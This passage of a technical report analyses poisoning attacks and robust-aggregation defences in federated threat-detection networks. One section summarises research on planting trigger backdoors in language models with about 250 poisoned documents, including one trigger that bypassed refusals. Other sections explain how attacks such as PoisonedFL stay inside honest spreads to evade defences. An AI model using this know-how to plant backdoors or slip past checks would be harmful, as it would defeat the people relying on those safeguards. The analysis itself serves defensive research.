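Removing a bad member also harms a small network, which loses that member's honest data. Malkani separated this loss from the effect of the attack by repeating each simulation without the hostile hospital. In a heart-disease dataset from four hospitals, the largest held 40.9 per cent of the training data. When it attacked, the loss of its honest data reduced accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 percentage points under robust rules that counted each hospital equally. The manipulated updates changed accuracy by no more than 2.6 points. Even a perfect check would have prevented only the effect of the manipulated updates, because the other three hospitals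 could not replace the missing patients.

### What the 250-document study adds

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that poisoned data don't always matter less when they make up a smaller share of the total, contrary to what Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents hidden in the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

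The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

The researchers found the same pattern when they trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, further on a smaller dataset. This time the trigger made the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and the model still behaved normally without the trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

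A threat-intelligence network can't assume it is safe just because only a tiny percentage of its data is poisoned. A member with millions of honest log entries might still teach the model something harmful through a few hundred bad ones. But the figure of 250 doesn't apply to these networks.

Souly and colleagues trained each model in one place, so every poisoned document directly affected the final model. In a federated network, poisoned entries affect one member's local model, which the aggregator then averages with the others. Averaging should weaken the effect, but a malicious member can repeat the attack every round and scale up its updates. The experiment doesn't show what the net effect would be.

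The backdoor was also easy to plant because the clean documents presumably never contained the trigger phrase, so the model learned nothing from them that would counter it. In CELEST's terms, there were no helpers. A detector would be harder to poison if other members contributed correct examples of the same malware, as the CELEST trial showed. A backdoor with a trigger that no honest member has seen would be closer to the language-model case.

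Model size may also matter. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, and the smallest model in the study had about 800 times as many weights as the CELEST detector. A small detector might need more poisoned examples to learn the hidden rule.

Finally, a backdoor can fade if the model keeps training on clean data. In a related test, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it further on clean text only. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. A federated network retrains constantly, so updates from honest members might weaken a backdoor in the same way once the attacker stopped, but an attacker that takes part in every round can keep submitting poisoned updates.

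## Can a bad update be recognised by comparing it with the others?

Comparing updates exposes crude sabotage, but it can't reliably distinguish a careful attacker from an honest member with unusual data, such as the first member to see a new attack.

Most networks that compare updates use robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a merging rule that limits the influence of a few strange updates. Raj P V and colleagues note that such a rule can work without identifying the bad members.

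### The main merging rules

Suppose seven members each send a change to the same weight. Six are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, which average 1.1. The seventh sends −19. The plain mean of all seven is −1.77, so the weight moves the wrong way.

The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately. The aggregator sorts the values it received for that weight and takes the middle one, here 1.0. With an even number of members, it takes the mean of the middle two.

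For the trimmed mean, the aggregator also takes each weight separately, drops the β highest and β lowest values, and averages the rest. With β = 1, it drops −19 and 1.5, and the other five values average 1.02.

Krum compares whole updates and selects a single one as the result. The aggregator first decides on the largest number of bad members, $c$, that it wants to allow for. It then scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours:

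$$\text{Krum}(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\underset{V_i}{\arg\min}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2$$

Here $V_i$ is the update from member $i$, $n$ is the number of members, and $N(i)$ contains the $n-c-2$ updates closest to $V_i$. In the example, with $c=1$, each update has four neighbours. The value 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.15, so Krum selects it. The value −19 has a score of about 1,592. *XFED* (2026) describes a variant called Multi-Krum, in which the aggregator selects several updates and averages them.

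Norm clipping shortens every update that is longer than a limit $\tau$ but keeps its direction, and then takes the average:

$$V_i' = V_i\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert V_i\rVert}\right)$$

With a limit of 2, the −19 becomes −2 and the average is 0.66. The attacker still lowers the average, but only by a limited amount.

Similarity methods compare the directions of updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) separates outliers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the example, −19 has a similarity of −1 with every other update. Clustering methods sort the updates into groups, and many keep only the largest group.

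FoolsGold, another similarity method, gives less weight to members whose updates closely resemble each other over many rounds, on the assumption, as *FedFG* (2026) explains, that they are colluding attackers. But honest members can also send similar updates. In the botnet tests on CTU-13, members that faced the same campaign sent updates in similar directions, so FoolsGold might penalise two honest banks because the same criminals had attacked both.

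Each rule depends on assumptions about how many members are bad and how similar the honest ones are. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) is the source for the limits of the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Bulyan selects a set of updates with Krum, then averages the values nearest the median for each weight.

| Rule | Bad members allowed among $n$ | Allowed among ten | What honest members must have in common |
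|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Fewer than half | 4 | Similar values for each weight |
| Trimmed mean | At most β, where β is less than half of $n$ | 4, if β = 4 | Similar values for each weight |
| Krum | Fewer than $(n-2)/2$ | 3 | Updates close together as a whole |
| Bulyan | At most $(n-3)/4$ | 1 | Both of the above |
| Norm clipping | No fixed number, but the harm grows with each one | – | Updates of similar length |
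| Keeping the larger of two clusters | Fewer than half | 4 | Updates that form one group |

By these limits, Krum needs at least five members to tolerate one bad member, and Bulyan needs seven. The aggregator also has to set $c$ or β without knowing how many members are bad. Setting it too low can let attackers through, while setting it too high discards honest contributions.

### Updates that stay within the honest spread

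An attacker who knows these rules has no reason to send −19. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes an attack called "A Little Is Enough" (LIE), in which the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates and sends the mean minus a small multiple of the standard deviation.

In the example, the honest values have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.24, so the attacker might send 0.86. The trimmed mean then drops the honest 0.8 and keeps the attacker's value. The result is 1.03, compared with 1.08 if only the six honest members had taken part. The shift is small, but the attacker can make a similar one in every weight and every round.

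Rules that measure the distance between whole updates can also miss a large change to a single weight. Suppose a detector has 750,000 weights, about the size of the one in CELEST, and each honest member differs from the average by 0.01 in every weight. Each honest member's distance from the average is then 0.01 × √750,000, or about 8.7. An attacker could send the average for every weight but one, shift that one by 8.7, and be no further from the average than an honest member. A median taken separately for each weight would catch this change, which is why Bulyan adds a step of that kind to Krum.

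The aggregator has to accept any update that an honest member might plausibly send, so an attacker can send any harmful update that stays within those limits. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), for example, describes an attack that keeps its updates within the usual range, length and angle while gradually steering the global model.

Fang and colleagues first showed that manipulated updates could do serious damage even under the robust rules, which came with mathematical guarantees. Earlier work had demonstrated such updates only against the plain mean. The team worked out which way the global model would move without an attack, then searched for updates that would push it as far as possible the other way under the rule in use. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this raised the error rate under Krum from 0.11 to 0.75. Label flipping and other attacks on the training data had little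 success against the same rules.

The guarantees hold, but they limit how fast the error can grow only up to an unknown constant, which Fang and colleagues point out can make a large difference in practice. The attacker didn't always need to know which rule was in use, since updates crafted against one rule also harmed others to varying degrees. The researchers estimated the worst case with an attacker that sees every honest member's data and model, and also considered one that sees only the members it controls.

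### Small pushes in the same direction

In many such attacks, the changes made in one round partly cancel those made in another. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) measured how often an attack that raised a weight in one round lowered it in the next. In the last 1,500 or so rounds of one test, the attack by Fang and others reversed the direction of its changes to more than 40 per cent of the weights each round, so the changes cancelled out and the model recovered.

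In the PoisonedFL attack, the attacker randomly decides at the start whether to push each weight up or down, and keeps to that choice throughout. After each round, the attacker checks whether the global model has moved in the chosen direction. If it hasn't, the aggregator has probably been filtering out the attacker's updates, so the attacker sends smaller ones. The attacker needs only the global models, which every member receives.

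Xie and colleagues tested the PoisonedFL attack on five datasets against plain averaging and eight defences, including the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and norm clipping. It raised the error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, the model did about as badly as random guessing, or worse. On one dataset, the attack raised the error under the trimmed mean from 2.14 to 88.73 per cent. The older attack by Fang and others raised it to only 5.66 per cent, even though that attack had access to all the honest updates.

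Tracking members' behaviour across rounds doesn't solve the problem. The FLDetector defence looks for members whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, because an honest member always trains on its own data while many attackers make up something new each time. The PoisonedFL attack is designed to be consistent, so it gets past this check. The PoisonedFL paper also tests a defence that looks for members whose updates always push in the same direction. The attack evaded this defence by randomly reversing a small part of its pattern in each round, which weakened it only slightly.

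These tests used 1,200 honest participants and 240 fake ones. An attacker could simulate that many fake participants in a phone network, but would struggle to do so in a consortium that vets its members. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the merging rules are weak than that a group of banks is likely to face this attack. PoisonedFL also aims to ruin the whole model, so the tests don't show whether the same method could hide a single malware family.

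### Honest members can look like attackers

Robust aggregation rules can fail without any attacker when members' data is uneven. Suppose five honest members want to raise a weight by 1 and six want to lower it by 1. The mean is −0.09, a fair compromise, but the median and Krum both return −1, which does not reflect what almost half the members wanted.

Karimireddy and colleagues found the same effect when training on MNIST. In their first test, 20 honest members had data in which some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, they divided the data by digit and added an attack called mimic, in which five of 25 members copy one honest member. No comparison can expose the copies, because they are identical to a genuine update, but they give the copied member too much influence.

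The table gives accuracy in per cent. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping limits how far each update can be from an initial guess at the average. Bucketing is the researchers' own remedy. The aggregator first averages the updates in small random groups, which are pairs here, and then applies the aggregation rule to those averages.

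| Rule | No attackers | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.75 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Median | 80.36 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

All five rules scored above 97 per cent when the data was evenly distributed and there were no attackers. On the uneven data, models trained with Krum, the median or the geometric median learned only the two or three most common digits. In the mimic test, every robust rule did worse than the plain mean.

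A better rule could reduce these losses, but Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that some error is unavoidable in the worst case. The aggregator should ignore an unusual update from an attacker and use one from an honest member, but it can't tell which it has received.

Their theorem says that for any training algorithm, there is a set of members for which the resulting model $\hat{x}$ satisfies

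$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\hat{x})-f^\star\right]\ \ge\ \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(\hat{x})\rVert^2\ \ge\ \Omega\!\left(\delta\zeta^2\right)$$

Here $f$ is the average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) over the honest members, and $f^\star$ is its lowest possible value. The gradient $\nabla f$ is the slope of that loss, and it reaches zero when no small change would improve the model. The share of bad members is at most $\delta$. The spread among honest members, measured as the average squared distance between each one's gradient and their mean gradient, is at most $\zeta^2$. The symbol Ω means "at least some fixed multiple of".

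The theorem assumes that each honest member's loss is 1-smooth, meaning that its slope can't change too abruptly, and $\mu$-strongly convex, meaning that it is bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least $\mu$. The losses of neural networks are not bowl-shaped, but a method guaranteed to do better for all losses would have to do better for these simple ones too.

The unavoidable error grows with both the share of bad members and the spread among honest ones, and more training doesn't remove it. If either is zero, the lower bound on the error is zero. A suitable rule can bring the squared gradient down to the order of $\delta\zeta^2$, so the bound can't be raised in general. But it describes the worst case, and a particular network may do much better.

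There is one way out. If the model is flexible enough to fit every honest member's data at once, honest members agree more and more as training goes on, and an attacker stands out. Mathematically, the spread must shrink along with the average gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{j}\,\lVert\nabla f_j(x)-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2\ \le\ B^2\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2,\qquad B^2<\frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta}$$

In this formula, $f_j$ is the loss of honest member $j$, and $c$ is a constant that describes the quality of the merging rule. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large modern models usually fit all the data in this way. But the condition also requires $B^2$ to be small, which is hard to achieve when only one member has new information to contribute.

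### When the outlier is a discovery

Suppose ten honest members train a detector that already handles all the known attacks. One member encounters a new kind of ransomware, and training on it raises the weight on the ransomware's signature to 1. The other nine have never seen this ransomware and leave the weight at 0.

Suppose nine members send an update of 0 and a tenth, which has made a discovery, sends 1. The mean is 0.1, so the network learns a little and will learn more in later rounds. The median is 0. The trimmed mean with β = 1 is also 0, because it drops the 1 and one of the zeros. Krum gives 0 because it selects one of the nine identical updates, and so does a method that keeps the larger of two clusters. These four methods lose the discovery because they cannot distinguish it from an attack by one member.

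With the median, the new signature has no effect until five of the ten members have seen the ransomware. The trimmed mean starts to reflect the signature when a second member reports it, but protecting against two attackers requires setting β to 2, which delays this until a third member does. Making a rule withstand more attackers therefore means that more members must suffer a new attack before the others get any warning.

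Norm clipping is gentler. If the limit is 1, the discoverer's update is kept in full and the average stays at 0.1. But an attacker can also send an update of size 1. If one of the other nine members sends −1, the average returns to 0 and the discovery is lost again. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would halve the influence of both the attacker and the discoverer.

If the same numbers are gradients, the spread $\zeta^2$ is 0.09, and allowing for one bad member in ten makes $\delta\zeta^2$ 0.009. The average gradient is 0.1, and its square is 0.01. So, leaving aside the unknown constant in the theoretical limit, the error that no rule can guarantee to avoid is about as large as the entire signal from the new attack.

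The exception for flexible models does not apply either. Here $B^2$ would have to be at least 0.09 / 0.01 = 9, but the proof would require it to be below about 0.17 even if the constant $c$ were as low as 1.

The loss would be less clear-cut in a real detector, because what it learns is spread over many weights and the other members' values are never exactly zero. But the MNIST test without attackers showed a similar effect in actual training. Using the median favoured the common digits and made the model worse at the rare ones, which correspond to new attacks in a security network.

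### Ways to keep unusual members

Bucketing improved the results on MNIST considerably, but the median still discards a discovery made by a single member. If one of ten members submits a value of 1 and the rest submit 0, averaging them in random pairs gives one pair a value of 0.5 and the other four 0, so the median is still 0. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) also criticises the method for relying on random groups, which don't always reduce the spread. In the worst case, each attacker lands in a different group, so pairing doubles the share of bad inputs.

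The network could instead group members by sector and merge models only within each group, such as banks or hospitals. Members of one sector probably have more similar data, which would reduce the spread of their updates. But a network of ten might then consist of groups of three or four, and Krum's guarantee needs at least five members to allow for one attacker. The first bank to see a new attack would still be an outlier among banks. Grouping by sector would also prevent hospitals from learning what the banks know.

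Personalised models let each member keep part of the model for itself, for example by training the last layers only on its own logs. A member that discovers an attack can then keep detecting it even if the aggregator drops its update. A poisoned global model may also do less harm to members that rely partly on their own training. But the other nine members still don't learn about the new ransomware.

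Several defences use information from earlier rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues have each member send a running average of its recent gradients, which removes some of the random variation between rounds and makes attacks like LIE harder to hide. It doesn't remove the differences that arise because members have different data. *GShield* learns what honest updates normally look like and compares new ones with that baseline. This can help against a member that suddenly changes its behaviour, but an honest member's updates also change when it encounters a new attack.

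Memory could be more useful if the aggregator set an unusual update aside instead of deleting it. If a second member later sent a similar update, the aggregator could merge both. However, this would delay the first update, and an attacker that controlled two members could send both.

Another approach is to train several global models on different subsets of members and let them vote on each log entry. Xie and colleagues describe one such method, FLCert, which can guarantee a minimum accuracy against any attack if few enough members are bad. But if the subsets don't overlap, only one of the models has learned from the member that discovered the ransomware, and the others outvote it.

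### Two methods from 2026

*PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison method built for intrusion detection. It examines the second-to-last layer of each local model, which represents the traffic just before the detector decides whether that traffic is malicious. An autoencoder, a small network trained to summarise data in fewer numbers, compresses that layer. The system then scores the layer's similarity to the same layer of the previous global model, divides the members into two clusters by score, and averages the models in the larger cluster. A shared ledger run by several organisations replaces the central server, and members add random noise to their models for privacy.

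The researchers simulated 20 members on two public collections of network traffic, with two, four or eight attackers. With eight attackers and evenly distributed data, most honest members had similarity scores above 0.8 and most attackers were below 0.6. Uneven data lowered the honest members' scores by about 0.1, which narrowed the gap.

The detector scored 0.41 without a defence and 0.93 with PenTiDef when eight members flipped their labels on uneven data from CIC-IDS2018, one of the two collections. Two older methods that also compare internal layers, FLARE and FedCC, reached 0.90 and 0.92. Against updates designed to fool Krum, FLARE scored 0.92 and PenTiDef 0.89. Another table in the paper gives PenTiDef 0.95 in what appears to be the same test, and that 0.06 gap is larger than most of PenTiDef's leads over the older methods. The results show that comparing internal layers can stop known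 attacks on threat data, but not that PenTiDef is clearly the best way to do it.

Phan and colleagues tested only the distinction between benign and malicious traffic, and they leave colluding attackers and those who adapt to the defence for future work. PenTiDef also always makes two clusters and discards the smaller one, even if all members are honest. That cluster could well contain the members that have seen something new.

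Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, criticise this kind of forced division. Their method needs at least two members that the aggregator knows to be honest, and it uses them as reference points. It works as follows:

1. The aggregator reduces every update to two numbers, chosen to capture the largest differences between members.
2. It groups updates that lie close together. The distance between two of the known honest members determines how close they must be.
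3. It keeps the group nearest the known honest members, along with isolated updates that belong to no group, and drops the other groups.
4. A small neural network generates artificial updates around the edge of the honest group. These act as stepping stones that connect isolated honest updates to it.
5. The aggregator groups everything again, drops whatever is still outside the honest group, and averages the real updates that remain.

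The average gives every member equal weight, so a member gains nothing by overstating its sample count. The simulated attackers could also behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, with 20 members under the LIE attack. FLTrust compares updates with one the server trains on its own clean data, and FLGuardian clusters the updates layer by layer.

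| Method | No attack | Up to 10% attackers | Up to 60% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 82.03 | 37.07 | 16.84 |
| Median | 62.13 | 31.89 | 16.46 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.19 | 36.19 | 16.65 |
| Krum | 73.46 | 73.25 | 17.16 |
| FLTrust | 80.56 | 56.48 | 20.19 |
| FLGuardian | 81.40 | 80.38 | 16.56 |
| EnCAgg | 81.57 | 81.01 | 80.69 |

The median did worse than the plain mean in all three cases, scoring almost 20 points lower even without an attack. EnCAgg was barely ahead of FLGuardian when 10 per cent of members were malicious. It was far ahead at 60 per cent, where honest members are in the minority and methods that rely on the majority fail.

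Zhang and colleagues also tested EnCAgg against an attacker who knows how it works and sees the honest updates. The aggregator reduces each update to two numbers and compares those, so the attacker keeps both numbers normal and hides the damage in what the reduction leaves out. EnCAgg still reached 97.51 per cent accuracy when 10 per cent of members were attackers. At 60 per cent it reached 94.67 per cent, while the other methods fell to between 70 and 76 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a test against standard attacks alone, although the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence.

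EnCAgg has not solved the problem of an honest member that is alone in discovering a new attack. It assumes that attackers' updates differ from honest ones more than honest updates differ from one another, and the researchers tested it on images and news recommendations, not on threat data. The artificial updates that should keep unusual honest members from being rejected improved performance by only about 0.1 points in a test on the news data. If a bank had the first example of a new attack, its update might be too far from those of the known honest members for the artificial updates to bridge the gap, and the aggregator would then drop the bank's update.

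## Can a contributed model be judged by testing it on data?

Testing can expose a model that has become worse at something the testers already have examples of. It can't show that a model is free of hidden behaviour, and it helps little with an attack that nobody in the network has seen.

The network checks each contribution against a trusted test set, which consists of labelled examples believed to be clean. Unlike a comparison of updates, this test doesn't depend on what most members send, so an honest member can pass even if its update differs from all the others, and attackers can fail even if they are in the majority.

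### Two ways to use clean data

The simplest method is to run each local model on the trusted test set and reject the ones that do badly. Fang and colleagues, whose attack defeated several robust merging rules, also tried two defences of this kind. One removed the local models that most increased the global model's error rate, and the other removed those that led to a large loss. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) reports that neither was effective enough.

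Rejecting models with low scores also penalises honest members with unusual data. One check that Al Mallah and colleagues propose therefore compares each member's scores with its own earlier ones. Scores on the test data should improve over time if a member is really training, but not if it makes up its updates. However, they designed their defence against attackers who want to ruin the whole model. They point out that an attacker with a specific target does train towards a steady goal, so this kind of check may well miss a member planting a backdoor.

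The other method uses the clean data for training. In FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) introduced, the server acts like an extra member with a small clean dataset. Each round works as follows:

1. The server trains the current global model on its clean data, which gives it an update of its own.
2. It gives every member's update a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between that update and its own. A negative score becomes zero.
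3. It rescales every member's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

In symbols:

$$TS_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i\cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right),\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sum_{j} TS_j}\sum_{i} TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Here $g_0$ is the server's update, $g_i$ is the update from member $i$, $TS_i$ is that member's trust score, and $g$ is the merged update. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, so a member gains nothing by overstating it.

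Suppose a detector has two weights, one for known attacks and one for a new kind of ransomware. The server has examples only of known attacks, so its update is (1, 0). A bank sends (2, 0), which gets a score of 1 and is scaled down to (1, 0). A hospital that has seen both kinds of attack sends (0.6, 0.8), which gets a score of 0.6. An attacker sends (−19, 0), which gets a score of zero. The merged update is (0.85, 0.30), so the detector learns something about the ransomware. Taking the median of each weight would have left the ransomware weight unchanged.

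However, the server's data don't test the second weight. If the attacker sends (0.6, −0.8) instead, it gets the same score as the hospital, and the merged value for the ransomware falls to 0. If the hospital had trained only on the ransomware and sent (0, 1), its score would have been 0 and the server would have ignored it.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust mainly on images. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated members, 20 of them malicious, and 100 clean images on the server. The first three rows give the error rate. The last row gives the share of trigger-carrying images that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted.

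| Test | Plain mean | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Attack tailored to the trimmed mean and median | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Attack tailored to FLTrust | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Backdoor success | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The server's clean data alone was not enough to train a model as accurate as FLTrust's. On unevenly distributed handwritten digits, a model trained only on the server's 100 images had an error rate of 0.21, compared with 0.05 for FLTrust.

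These are strong results, but they depend on the attack. In the EnCAgg trials, FLTrust did much worse under the LIE attack, even when at most a tenth of the members were malicious. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks than theirs may exist.

The clean data also have to resemble the members' data. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a balanced set has 10 per cent of its images in each. The error rate under the tailored attack rose from 0.20 to 0.27 when 40 per cent of the server's images came from one class, and to 0.68 when 60 per cent did. At 80 per cent, the error rate was 0.90 even without an attack, which is no better than guessing.

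A balanced set is harder to assemble for threat detection than for images. If a network drew 100 log entries at random from traffic like that in CTU-13, about two would be malicious. The network would have to pick the attacks by hand, and its choice would determine which members the server trusts. Cao and colleagues suggest that a company can ask its employees to label 100 examples, which is easy for handwritten digits, but labelling malware traffic takes an analyst.

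### Admitting email models by benchmark score

*Enhancing the Resilience of a Federated Learning Global Model* (Venčkauskas, Toldinas and colleagues, 2025) applies the reject-by-score method to spam filters. Each member trains a simple statistical classifier on 22 features taken from technical details of its email, such as the headers, so the message text stays private. The server tests every model on four public email collections: SpamAssassin, CDMC2010, Enron-Spam and TREC07p.

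It then averages two scores over the four collections, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient. The coefficient runs from −1 for a filter that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right. The server merges a model only if its average F1 exceeds 0.6574 and its average coefficient exceeds 0.32.

The researchers simulated ten members by dividing up 37,612 messages from TREC07p. In one trial, all ten members were honest, and the server accepted nine of their models. In the other, all ten swapped every label, marking spam as legitimate and legitimate messages as spam, and the server rejected all their models. The table shows how the global model changed in each trial, and how it would have changed if the server had merged the bad models.

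| Share classified correctly | Before the updates | After merging the nine honest models | After merging the ten bad models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 94.9% | 98.0% | 41.7% |
| Legitimate mail | 50.1% | 39.7% | 1.8% |

The test clearly separated the two groups, but swapping every label is one of the crudest possible attacks. Venčkauskas and colleagues did not test a member that mislabels only one phishing campaign, or a mixture of honest and dishonest members. They argue that benchmark testing also protects against backdoors, but report no experiment on this.

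The trial with honest members also shows that a high score doesn't guarantee an improvement. After the server merged the nine models that had passed, the filter caught more spam but flagged 60 per cent of legitimate mail. The server also rejected an honest member, probably the one with the least data, since dividing 37,612 messages into files of 4,000 leaves only about 1,600 for the tenth.

The thresholds are also poorly justified. The researchers chose the 0.32 threshold after seeing how the honest models scored. They say the F1 threshold is the initial model's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity, but the published rates, 0.949 and 0.501, give 0.475. Multiplying the model's precision on spam by its precision on legitimate mail does give about 0.657, so they may have used the wrong figures.

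One of the four benchmarks was half of TREC07p, and the members' data came from the other half. A real member's email would probably differ more from the benchmarks, so the server might reject more models from honest members than it did here.

### DTrust, step by step

DTrust, the defence built into CELEST, divides the testing between the members and the server. No single test set has to cover every attack, because each member tests for the attacks it knows. It works as follows:

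1. Each participating member keeps a small set of labelled log entries, called its trust dataset. It might contain traffic to a domain that VirusTotal rates as malicious.
2. When a new global model arrives, the member measures the model's loss on this set and compares it with the lowest loss of any earlier global model.
3. If the loss has risen too far, the member alerts the server. It sends its trust dataset and the number of the round in which the model did best.
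4. The server uses outside threat-intelligence services to confirm that the entries are malicious. It also checks that the earlier model did well on them and that the current one does much worse.
5. The server merges the previous round's updates again, leaving out a different member each time, and tests each result on the trust dataset.
6. If the loss is much lower without a particular member, the server removes that member and reverts to a model without its update. It also tells the member, so that the member can investigate.

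The member and the server both measure the relative increase in loss:

$$\text{member's alarm}=\frac{L-L_{\min}}{L_{\min}},\qquad \text{effect of member } m=\frac{L_{t-1}-L'_{t-1}}{L'_{t-1}}$$

$L$ is the current loss at the testing member, and $L_{\min}$ is the lowest so far. $L_{t-1}$ is the loss of the model merged from all the previous round's updates, and $L'_{t-1}$ is the loss when the server leaves out member $m$.

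Suppose a bank's lowest loss was 0.20 and the new model has a loss of 0.50. The increase is 150 per cent, so the bank raises the alarm. The loss would have been 0.49 without the hospital's update, so that update made almost no difference. It would have been 0.22 without the university's update, which therefore raised the loss by about 127 per cent, and the server removes it.

Ongun and colleagues tested DTrust against the scaled attack described earlier, with five malicious members and five helpers among the 30. The results after one day of training, in PR-AUC, were as follows.

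| Hidden pattern | Attack, no defence | Attack, with DTrust | Clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft by CosmicDuke | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Attack on home routers | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ThinkPHP exploit | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

In all three cases, DTrust detected the poisoning in fewer than four rounds, or less than two hours. Limiting the size of updates was not enough by itself, as the score in the CosmicDuke case still fell to 0.11 when that was the only defence.

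This is some of the most relevant evidence for testing, because the benign traffic came from real networks and the attackers wanted to hide specific patterns. It also shows that members who know an attack can protect that knowledge from poisoning even if they are a minority. In principle, one member with a sample of new ransomware could do this.

But the trials suited DTrust, partly because the attackers started only after the global model had time to learn the pattern. To confirm that performance has dropped, the server needs an earlier model that did well on the trust dataset. If an attacker suppresses a pattern from the beginning, there may be no such model. The member would see a detector that had never learned to recognize its ransomware, but that could also happen if the other members' models needed more training.

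An attacker could also make small changes over many rounds. The member's alarm would eventually go off because it compares the current loss with the lowest so far. But the server would examine only the latest updates, each of which might have done little harm. Ongun and colleagues suggest storing several rounds of updates and measuring their combined effect.

Leaving out one member at a time can also fail if two attackers each send enough to break the model alone, because the model stays broken whichever one the server removes. DTrust coped with five attackers in the trials, but those attackers weren't trying to shield one another.

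The method also reduces privacy. A member that raises the alarm has to send some of its log entries to the server, which federated learning otherwise avoids. The server also needs access to each member's update. If the updates were hidden, it could still return to an older model, but it couldn't identify the member responsible.

### Why a good score proves little

A test covers only the traffic in the test set. If a kind of traffic makes up a share $p$ of all log entries, a random test set of $m$ entries contains none of it with probability $(1-p)^m$. For an attack that accounts for one entry in 10,000, a set of 100 entries has a 99 per cent chance of containing no example. It takes about 30,000 entries to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, and a single example would still be weak evidence of how well the model detects the attack.

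Even a huge random sample wouldn't reveal a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary traffic. The testers would have to guess the trigger.

Testers can add rare attacks to the test data by hand, but only those they already know about. This limits DTrust too, since the helpers in its trials had labelled examples before the poisoning began. Testing therefore works better for malware that several members have already recorded than for the new attacks that make the network worth joining.

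Test data also go out of date. The four email collections all date from 2010 or earlier, so they contain no current phishing. Attackers can change their methods much faster than that. CELEST's live detector did much worse in the trial where the malware also rotated its domain, and testing on data from two months earlier would not have revealed this weakness.

Some of the test labels may be wrong. If a harmless domain is labeled malicious, an honest member's model loses points for classifying it correctly. One such error hardly matters among thousands of examples, but it could matter in a trust dataset with only a few dozen.

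An attacker can also poison the test data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if this happens, which it could if the server collects the data from the internet or an insider tampers with them. Poisoning a few examples could have a large effect, because the server uses just 100 to weight every member's update. DTrust reduces the risk by checking samples with services such as VirusTotal, but attackers have misled VirusTotal before, as in the ransomware case in NIST's taxonomy.

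Finally, members can train for a test they know. Anyone can download the four email collections, add them to the training data and get a good score while mislabelling everything else. A free rider's copied model will pass even without this training. Keeping the test set secret helps, but members still learn something about it each time the server accepts or rejects a model. The network would have to replace the examples regularly, which takes more of its analysts' time.

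### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

More and better test data would not completely solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose computing time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

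One example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of past applications. But the company could still build in a mechanism that approves any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, and charge applicants to use it.

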